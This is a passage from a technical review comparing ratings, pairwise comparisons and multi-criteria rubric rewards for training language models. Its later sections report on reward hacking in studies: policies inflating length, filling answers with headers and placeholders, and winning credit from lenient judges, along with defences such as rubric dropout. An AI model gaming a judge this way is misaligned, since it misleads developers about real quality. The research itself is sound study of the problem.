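The assumption does seem to fail often. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise comparisons for the same responses, all written by a small language model called Alpaca. They then checked whether the comparison agreed with the order of the two ratings, using 500 pairs judged by people and about 42,000 judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

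| Ratings and comparison | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings differ, comparison is a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the two kinds of feedback disagree in nearly 60% of cases. Most of these disagreements involve a tie, and reversals are much rarer. The reversals are still worrying, because in pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time for people and somewhat more often for GPT-3.5.

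The inconsistency could also arise because people often disagree about which of two texts is better, even when they use the same format. A held-out annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit for some ties. The responses in inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality than those in consistent pairs. Still, the annotators' explanations suggest that they looked for different things when rating responses than when comparing them. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

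The choice of format also affected which reward model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People evaluated the picks against those of an older OpenAI model:

| Reward model | Gain in win rate, people compare | Gain in win rate, people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
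| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

When people compared the results, training on comparisons gave twice the gain over a randomly chosen response that training on ratings did, but this advantage disappeared when people rated the results. Perhaps ratings are too coarse to show a real improvement. Or perhaps the reward model learned to favour qualities that win side-by-side comparisons, such as a livelier style, which people care less about when they read one text alone. In either case, win rates like those in *ArenaRL* may favour policies trained on comparisons.

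Comparisons were also more expensive. The ratings cost $150 and the comparisons $600, partly because GPT-3.5 judged each pair in both orders.

### Collecting both kinds of label

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators rate and compare responses. For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two responses on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much. They couldn't call the two equal, but they could report that both had failed by marking them invalid. The researchers excluded those verdicts from the training data.

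The two kinds of label agreed far more than in the earlier study, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. However, annotators saw both responses while rating them, so the ratings weren't independent of the comparison. Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

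Wang and colleagues used these labels to train reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Because an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores the size of a win, they tried two ways of adding the strength of preference $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A margin version requires the winner to lead by more when the preference is stronger. Their own scaled version multiplies the loss for each pair by $m$, so a pair with a clear winner counts as much as three pairs with a narrow one. These are the scores on RewardBench:

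| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Recording the margin of preference raised the score by 1.2 points, but only with the scaled loss. Regression and scaled Bradley–Terry performed about equally well, and using both kinds of label raised the score slightly further. Extrapolating the combined model's weights brought its score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

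RewardBench can't measure the whole loss, though, because it only tests how well models rank two responses to the same prompt, not how well they rate the quality of each. A response's absolute quality matters outside the policy's update, for example when developers select training examples. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard everything below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and have no such cut-off.

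## Can one metric serve many kinds of reasoning?

Grades and rankings both order outputs from worst to best, but what makes one output better than another depends on the task. A proof sketch fails if one essential step is false, however well it reads. A diagnosis should name the likely illness and also rule out the dangerous ones. A policy analysis weighs gains for some people against losses for others, and two good analysts may reach opposite conclusions. A story can be good without being factually accurate.

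The criteria also come from different sources. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into those based on the task's own requirements, on observed model behaviour, and on outside knowledge such as legal statutes. A story's word limit belongs to the first kind, a list of the policy's usual mistakes in proofs to the second, and a clinical guideline to the third.

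An 8 out of 10 for a proof has little in common with an 8 for a story. Even within one task, a score depends on the judge's scoring method. Li and colleagues scored 20 pieces of writing that invented authorities or showed similar signs of gaming the reward. The average score, from 0 to 1, was 0.71 when the judge graded quality continuously, 0.96 when it used a checklist, and 0.42 when it deducted points for flaws.

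Differences in grading scale between tasks matter less under GRPO, because it compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, never a proof with a story. These differences matter more if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each group's grades. If story grades typically spread by 1.5 points and proof grades by 0.5, the stories would produce advantages three times as large.

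Scores also have to be comparable across domains if developers apply one pass mark to all of them. If a single reward model grades every domain, it has to learn each domain's standards. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

The harder problem arises within a single prompt, when the outputs are good in different ways.

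### Three answers and no obvious winner

Suppose a judge grades three answers to the same question from 1 to 3 on correctness, depth and clarity. The last three columns give the weighted averages under different weights, in the same order as the criteria:

| Answer | Correctness | Depth | Clarity | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
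| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Equal weights give a three-way tie, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. The second set of weights, which might suit a proof, ranks A first with an advantage of +1.39. The third set, which might suit an exploratory essay, ranks B first and gives A an advantage of −0.46. The judge's grades are the same in all three cases, but training makes A more likely under the second set of weights and less likely under the third.

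Comparing the answers in pairs doesn't identify a best one. If the answer that does better on more criteria wins each pair, B beats A on depth and clarity, A beats C on correctness and depth, and C beats B on correctness and clarity. This cycle is Condorcet's voting paradox, with criteria in place of voters.

In a round robin, each answer wins once and loses once, which is another three-way tie. In a knockout, one answer sits out the first round, and that answer always wins. If A sits out, for example, C beats B and then loses to A. The knockout produces a clear ranking, but that ranking depends on which answer sits out.

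Majority rule is also a choice about trade-offs, since it counts every criterion equally and ignores the size of each gap. A judge that gives an overall verdict on each pair can avoid the cycle by weighing the criteria consistently, but nobody has written those weights down. The weights matter unless one answer is at least as good as the others on every criterion. Brocai and Becker found hardly any outright cycles in practice, but their judges compared texts on a single quality.

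### The dispute over single-number rewards

Researchers had already argued about whether one number can represent several goals. The lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) quote the older "reward hypothesis", credited to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, that goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger in a complicated world needs perception to identify nuts, planning to choose where to hide them and memory to find them again. These abilities all serve the goal of minimising hunger, so nobody has to set a separate goal for each.

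Silver and colleagues' best example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It learned to balance influence against territory without anyone choosing weights for them. On this view, weights are a poor substitute for a reward that measures what we ultimately want. They also state that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that people can use feedback to express goals too fuzzy to define.

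Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can't represent every reasonable trade-off. Suppose three policy analyses score (9, 3), (3, 9) and (5.5, 5.5) for rigour and readability. A reader who needs both might choose the third, but no weighted average ranks it first, because its average is always 5.5 and one of the other two always averages at least 6.

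This is a good objection to weighted sums, though not to single numbers in general. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the balanced analysis wins with 5.5 against 3. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, in which any gain in correctness outweighs any gain in clarity. That is true for continuous scores, but a single number can represent such an order if the rubric has only a few grades. With grades from 1 to 3 and weights of 9, 3 and 1, one extra grade for correctness outweighs any loss on the other two criteria.

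The practical arguments from Vamplew and colleagues are stronger. If the system keeps a separate score for each objective, developers can see which trade-off led to a bad output. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when people change their priorities, whereas one trained on the total has no record of what went into it. The researchers add that engineers are seldom the right people to choose the trade-offs, and that others should be able to review and adjust them after deployment.

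However, Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with several rewards still needs some rule for choosing among trade-offs when it acts. GRPO needs such a rule too, because it uses one advantage per output. Keeping the scores separate postpones the choice of trade-off and makes it easier to revise, but a language model trained with one set of reward weights usually needs more training to follow another.

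AlphaZero's success also depended on a final result that everyone accepts. A travel plan comes close to having one, because the traveller could rate the trip afterwards. A policy analysis or an essay rarely has anything similar, so its reward has to come from someone's opinion of the text. Even if Silver and colleagues are right about intelligence, that may not help anyone grade an essay.

### Raters who want different things

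The people who supply preference labels may weigh the criteria differently, and the reward model usually can't see who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, with enough data, a Bradley–Terry model orders the outputs by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory:

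$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs and $p(a, b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, so the Borda count is an output's average share of the vote.

Suppose 50% of raters care only about correctness, 30% only about depth and 20% only about clarity. Answer A gets 50% of the votes against B and 80% against C, for an average of 65%. C averages 45% and B 40%. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gave the same order, so the choice of raters has set the weights. With equal numbers of each kind of rater, the majority preferences form a cycle, but the fitted reward model gives all three answers the same score.

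Votes don't record how much each rater cares, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers usefulness by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Usefulness rises by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users vote against mentioning the grants, so the Bradley–Terry model learns to score answers without them higher.

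Regression on numerical ratings would learn the average and keep the information about the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover this average, even with unlimited data. The two approaches agree when disagreement among raters is similar random noise for every output. Averages also have drawbacks, since raters often use the scale differently and a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else.

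Their experiment used a dataset in which some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response:

| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
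| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response and the system uses a value near the bottom of that range. A response that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range and so gets a low score. The remedy doesn't require a record of which standard each label used. Developers who have that record could instead train two reward models and choose the trade-off openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only what the reward models preferred and didn't train a policy with them.

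This problem arises when people apply different standards to the same prompt. Mixing proofs and stories in one dataset needn't cause it, because the prompt shows which standard applies. Using a single AI judge removes the disagreement among raters only by replacing their priorities with the judge's.

### Criteria written for each prompt

If different questions call for different trade-offs, one option is to write a rubric for each. In the three-answer example, a rubric could give more weight to correctness for a proof and to depth for an essay. Gunjal et al. and the QUEST project both write rubrics this way.

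Li and colleagues had the same judge score 128 pieces of writing twice, once with general criteria and once with criteria written for each prompt. The average score barely changed, from 0.687 to 0.678, but the typical spread among responses to the same prompt rose from 0.026 to 0.037. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83, so the specific criteria mostly preserved the broad pattern of scores while drawing finer distinctions between responses. The test doesn't show whether those distinctions were correct.

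Writing a separate rubric for each prompt helped very little in their training runs. A policy trained with a fixed rubric per prompt scored 56.5 on WritingBench, against 56.3 with one rubric for all writing. In roleplay, the scores were 60.0 and 59.9. Gunjal and colleagues' larger gains were in medicine and science, where each question involves particular facts that a general rubric would not cover.

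An alternative that takes fewer resources is to use one rubric per domain. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) derives a list of typical reasoning errors from a model's own attempts in each domain. In mathematics and code-patch completion, policies trained with a judge that used this list did better than policies trained with the same kind of judge without it. In mathematics, they also did better than a policy trained on a verifiable reward. Outputs can be checked in both domains, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for stories.

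### Normalising each criterion separately

A criterion may have more or less influence than its weight suggests. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, explains that when a system adds up several scores and normalises the total, the scores that vary most can dominate, whatever their weights.

Take four policy analyses, with a weight of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for readability. GDPO, the variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion before adding them up, reverses the order:

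| Accuracy | Readability | Weighted total | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 3 | 6.64 | −1.35 | +0.48 |
| 8.1 | 5 | 7.17 | −0.41 | +0.31 |
| 7.9 | 7 | 7.63 | +0.41 | −0.31 |
| 7.8 | 9 | 8.16 | +1.35 | −0.48 |

(GDPO also rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which the table leaves out.) Under GRPO, readability determines the outcome because the accuracy scores hardly differ, while GDPO gives accuracy more influence, as the weights were meant to ensure. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a gap of 0.4 in accuracy reflects a real difference. If it is noise in the judge's scores, GDPO has magnified the noise until it outweighs a large and real difference in readability.

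*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) supports its method with examples that use pass-or-fail criteria. If one of two outputs fails both criteria, GDPO gives the other twice as large an advantage for passing both as for passing one, while GRPO gives it the same advantage in either case. The paper also claims that GDPO can distinguish between three outputs with equal totals when two pass only the first criterion and the third passes only the second. This is wrong if the criteria have equal weights, because each output's normalised scores on the two criteria are equal and opposite, so every advantage is zero. The answers A, B and C also tie under GDPO, because their scores on each criterion have the same spread.

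*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners, proves that GRPO treats outputs with equal weighted totals alike, whereas GDPO generally doesn't. This difference favours GDPO only if the weights don't reflect what the developers want. If they chose the weights carefully, two outputs with the same total should be equally good, so GRPO should treat them alike.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics, coding and calling software tools, where a program can compute the rewards. On competition mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit, GDPO was up to 6.3% more accurate than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The evidence for open-ended tasks is more limited and comes mainly from the research reports of Yang and colleagues, where GDPO overtook summing the criteria only in the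 second pass through the data.

Liu and colleagues also found that weights may fail when one objective is much easier than another, because the policy tends to maximise the easy one even when the hard one has the larger weight. They had more success when they counted the easy reward only if the hard one reached a threshold. If depth and clarity count only when correctness is at least 2, answer B falls from 6 points to 1, while A and C stay at 6. That rule would suit a diagnosis, where a clear explanation of the wrong illness is worthless, but it would be an odd way to grade a story.

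### A different grader for each domain

Developers can also choose a suitable check for each domain instead of using one metric for all of them. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses absolute rewards in some domains, matching exact answers by rule, running code against tests and using trained models to recognise correct free-form answers. For search tasks, it uses a relative reward from a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons.

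*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions, and combines two checks on the same prediction. A judge, with instructions tailored to each domain, grades every prediction on five qualities, for a total between 5 and 25. A program also scores some predictions as either 0 or 25. The judge's grade counts nine times as much as the program's score.

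That ratio can be misleading, because the program's check, with only a tenth of the weight, decides the order of predictions that the judge scores almost alike. For example, if one prediction gets 22 from the judge but fails the check, and another gets 20 and passes, the second scores higher overall, 20.5 to 19.8.

Using several graders raises the question of whether training in one domain harms another. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and the use of tools. One approach trained a separate policy for each domain and then taught a single model to imitate all five. The other mixed the five domains in one run. These are some of the results:

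| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on its own domain | Five policies merged | Domains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v6) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Tools (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

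Mixing the domains lowered scores little or not at all on most benchmarks, with the clearest drop in code. It took 58% of the computing time of separate runs plus merging. Some skills transferred well between domains. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score to 58.5, higher than training on science did. But *To Mix or To Merge* reports that mixed training severely weakened the model's ability to check its own steps, a loss that doesn't show in the benchmark scores.

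These results are encouraging for developers who want to train one policy with many graders. But every domain had a verifiable reward, and none required the policy to write anything like an essay. Correct reasoning is rewarded in both mathematics and science, so it is unsurprising that they help each other. A policy that learns to be brief and literal for one domain might do worse at fiction, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

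### A reward that changes during training

Li and colleagues argue that even well-chosen criteria and weights stop working as the policy changes. A checklist that separates good drafts from bad ones early in training may be useless once every draft passes it. Their system, EvoRS, therefore revises the criteria, the scoring method and the way the scores combine while the policy trains.

Every five training steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and their scores and looks for a fault in the reward. It proposes several limited changes, such as a sharper criterion, a new checklist or a penalty for a particular flaw. The system rescores those responses under the current reward and each proposal. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault while preserving useful distinctions between responses, or keeps the current reward if none helps.

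At step 25 of a writing run, for example, GPT-5.4 found that responses to the same prompt had similar scores and that some read like filled-in templates. The system adopted stricter wording for three of the six criteria to penalise placeholders and details that sounded specific but had no support. The spread of scores on the test cases rose from 0.067 to 0.073.

GPT-5.4 only edits the reward. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, does the grading, and it also graded for the competing methods based on rubrics. Three other language models judged the trained policies on WritingBench and on CoSER, a roleplay benchmark whose overall score is the average of four qualities:

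| Reward | Writing | Roleplay | Consistent story | Human-like behaviour | True to character | Story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 57.0 |
| A fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 55.1 |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 54.5 |
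| Criteria from comparisons | 56.4 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 59.3 | 55.0 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 69.9 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

The roleplay results show that an overall score can obscure larger changes in individual qualities. With a fixed rubric per prompt, the overall score fell by only 0.9 points, but the policy became 2.0 points better at staying true to its character and 4.8 points worse at telling a good story. EvoRS improved all four qualities. In writing, its lead over the next best method was only half a point.

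GPT-5.4 probably designs rewards better than the smaller model that updated criteria for some of the competing methods, which could explain part of the lead. A control makes this difference unlikely to explain the whole lead. When Li and colleagues took the reward that EvoRS had reached by the end of training and used it from the start, the roleplay score was only 60.6, slightly below that of the untrained policy. Letting EvoRS revise the criteria but not the scoring or the combination gave 61.2. So changing the reward during training seems to matter, and so does being able to change more than the wording of the criteria.

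Revising the rubric makes each training step about 20% slower than using a fixed rubric for each prompt. Because the rubric changes during training, scores from different steps aren't comparable, so developers need a separate test to track the policy's progress. Writing and roleplay had separate training runs, each with its own evolving reward. No one has tested whether one such reward could work for both in a single run, or for proofs and diagnoses as well.

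## Which signal is harder to exploit during training?

Most tests of judges use a fixed set of texts, so a slight bias towards a confident tone causes a few wrong verdicts and no further harm. In training, the policy changes in response to the verdicts. Suppose 10% of a policy's travel plans sound confident, and the judge's bias makes each update raise the odds of a confident plan by half a percent. Nobody would notice one update, but after 1,000 the odds are about 147 times as high, and 94% of the plans sound confident.

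*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score $J$ as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's real quality, $B$ is the judge's combined bias, for example towards long or flattering text, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The noise largely cancels over many updates, but $B$ doesn't. On this definition, reward hacking happens when training increases $B$ instead of real quality.

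### When nearly every output passes

A fixed standard has a maximum score, and a policy can come close to it during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter policies earned 98% of the available reward on the medical prompts and 95% on the science prompts. GRPO's training signal then comes from the small differences that remain. If 15 of 16 outputs meet all of 20 equally weighted criteria and the last one misses a single criterion, which might be "uses clear headings", its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had missed all 20.

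Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues also tested the policy on questions from other benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used in training, graded the answers. On the medical test, the policy's score rose to 72% when graded by GPT-4o-mini, but when graded by Claude it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On the science test, the policy's score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

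Even if Claude is a harsher judge, constant harshness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The answers also looked worse late in training, when they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every science answer ran to the length limit, so some of the decline in science scores may come from answers being cut off.

### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

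A policy can also earn credit for criteria it hasn't met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how often this happens. It compares a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge was used in one run on medical prompts and one on science prompts, and all four of these main runs used the same policy model and settings. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and had three frontier models check whether the answers met them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

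With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The policy trained with the weak medical judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

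The most common mistake judges made was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. If a rubric asks for a café near the station and its opening hours, for example, a judge might give full credit to a plan that names only the café. Judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same.

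A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. The three frontier models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

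The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly wrong.

### Errors among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a judge's mistakes about the best outputs do most of the damage. They start from the ideal solution of a training problem that rewards the policy and penalises it for moving away from its starting point:

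$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original probability of output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_r$ is its probability after training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the ratio of the probability of an output with reward 1 to that of an output with reward 0.5 by 148. The trained model's behavior therefore depends almost entirely on which outputs the judge scores highest.

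If a judge orders the better half of the outputs correctly but reverses the order of the worse half, training still leads towards the best outputs. If the judge instead reverses the better half, an output of middling quality gets the highest reward, and hard enough training leaves the policy no better on average than when it started.

The theory assumes that the reward depends only on real quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same reward. A judge that favours confidently written plans breaks this assumption. The theory therefore applies better to a judge that can't distinguish good outputs from excellent ones than to a judge with a bias toward a particular style.

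Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 write each rubric from the prompt alone. Scores from these rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference on 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones, counting ties as disagreements. They then showed GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring responses from a pool, asked for criteria that would separate them, and repeated the process. One medical rubric gained a requirement that the response call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

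After four rounds of refinement with responses from a strong model, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 49.2%. The trained policy beat a fixed competitor on 21.7% of medical prompts with the initial rubrics, 31.4% with the refined ones, and 34.4% when the pool held responses from several strong models. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. The best refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

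The more varied pool produced the best policy even though its rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly less often on the stronger pairs (47.9%), so accuracy on those pairs can't fully explain the result. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the policies. HealthBench offers a partial check on this overlap because physicians wrote its criteria, and the score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

### A reward that grew with length

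*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a 66-word response. One answer has 688 words and another has 58. People rated the long answer 1 out of 5 and the short one 4, but GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model trained on comparisons, scored the long one higher, at 0.37 versus 0.22.

One bad score proves little, but a policy trained on this reward model learned the same preference. By step 60 it was writing answers as long as the system allowed. Li and colleagues compared it with a policy trained on PrefBERT, their own small reward model, which reads each answer together with a reference answer and learned from ratings on a five-point scale. Both policies started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

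| Reward | Average words per answer | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the long-winded policy as much improved, but human raters judged it worse than the untrained model. Those raters were four of the researchers, who evaluated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

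PrefBERT's policy also increased its share of answers with structured formatting from 29% to 81%. Annotators often found such answers easier to read, so this may be an improvement.

PrefBERT was trained on absolute ratings, but it also had different training data from GRM-Llama-3B and, unlike that model, received a reference answer as input. Any of these differences could explain its success. The answers in the three datasets average 185 words, which may be why the policy trained with PrefBERT gave short answers.

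### A standard that moves with the policy

Ranking has no ceiling, because some output always comes first however good the group becomes, but its standard moves with the policy. Suppose a judge favors plans that include the claim "this is the perfect day out". While only some plans in a group of eight include it, the claim helps them win, and such distractors misled pairwise judges far more often than judges that scored outputs separately. Once all eight plans include equally strong claims, the claims no longer affect the ranking, so the reward doesn't discourage them. If some claims are stronger than others, the plan with the most exaggerated one may still win, and the policy can keep escalating. An absolute criterion such as "sounds confident" can also be exploited, but once a plan meets it, further exaggeration adds no reward.

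Under GRPO, absolute grades don't penalise a fault shared by every response in a group either, because subtracting the group's average grade cancels the penalty. But if the rubric covers the fault and the judge detects it, the average grade in the training log still falls, which exposes a problem that ranks would hide.

### Shorter winners and more varied answers

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, tried to stop their policies from drifting towards longer answers and towards answers that all sound alike. The policies answer questions in the voice of a character, such as a poet or an emperor.

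For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, which the system pairs at random. The judge compares each pair in both orders. If its verdicts conflict, both responses drop out of the update. Otherwise, the reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} \gamma\, L_{\min}/L_i & \text{if response } i \text{ wins} \\ -\gamma & \text{if it loses} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant, $L_i$ is the response's length, and $L_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest winner in the group. If the winners have 100 and 200 words, the first gets $\gamma$ and the second gets half of that. A second term adds up to $\lambda$ for a response whose meaning is far from the average of its subgroup, as measured by an embedding model, which turns texts into points in space.

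The ablations used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first three scores run from 0 to 5, and the last column counts clusters of responses with similar meanings:

| Reward | Character's style | Character's knowledge | General answer quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 4.20 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| Scores (GRPO) | 4.88 | 4.79 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Scores and diversity | 4.22 | 4.32 | 2.72 | 7.67 |
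| Comparisons | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Comparisons and diversity | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

Comparisons beat scores on all three measures of quality, although the gains in style and knowledge are small. The diversity term restored some variety but lowered general answer quality. When combined with scores, it dominated the reward and produced very varied responses that fit the character poorly. One likely reason is that the scores were whole numbers from 0 to 5, so there were probably many ties in which only diversity affected which response got the higher reward.

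General answer quality, which measures whether the content is reasonable regardless of style, fell below the untrained model's level under every reward. The judge's instructions focus on the character, so responses that stay in character but neglect the question can still win. This looks like a shared fault that comparison failed to penalize. With a smaller Qwen3 model, however, general answer quality rose under all the rewards that Cao and colleagues tried, and most with GRPO's scores.

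The length rule is itself relative, so if every winner doubles in length, $L_{\min}/L_i$ stays the same and the extra length is not penalized. In the paper's sample responses, the policy trained this way writes several times as much as the GRPO policy, and one response repeats a passage word for word. These samples may not be typical, and Cao and colleagues report no run without the length rule, so its effect is unknown.

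### Defences

Changing the criteria gives the policy a less stable target. EvoRS rewrites them during training. Yang and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. At each step, they ignore a random part of every rubric, the same part for the whole group. With about half of the criteria missing, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% with the full rubric. Dropping about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

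The method slows the decline more than it raises the peak. In medicine, the best score at any checkpoint was 31.5% with half of the criteria dropped and 31.2% with the full rubric. A developer who stopped the full-rubric run at its peak would have done at least as well as one who trained to the end with dropout. Finding that peak requires an outside judge, however. Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and if only one of a pair is dropped, the other still rewards the same shortcut. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. Each result comes from a single run.

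Another defence is to let a program check whatever it can. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't fill in an answer that the response doesn't contain. A judge assesses the remaining criteria.

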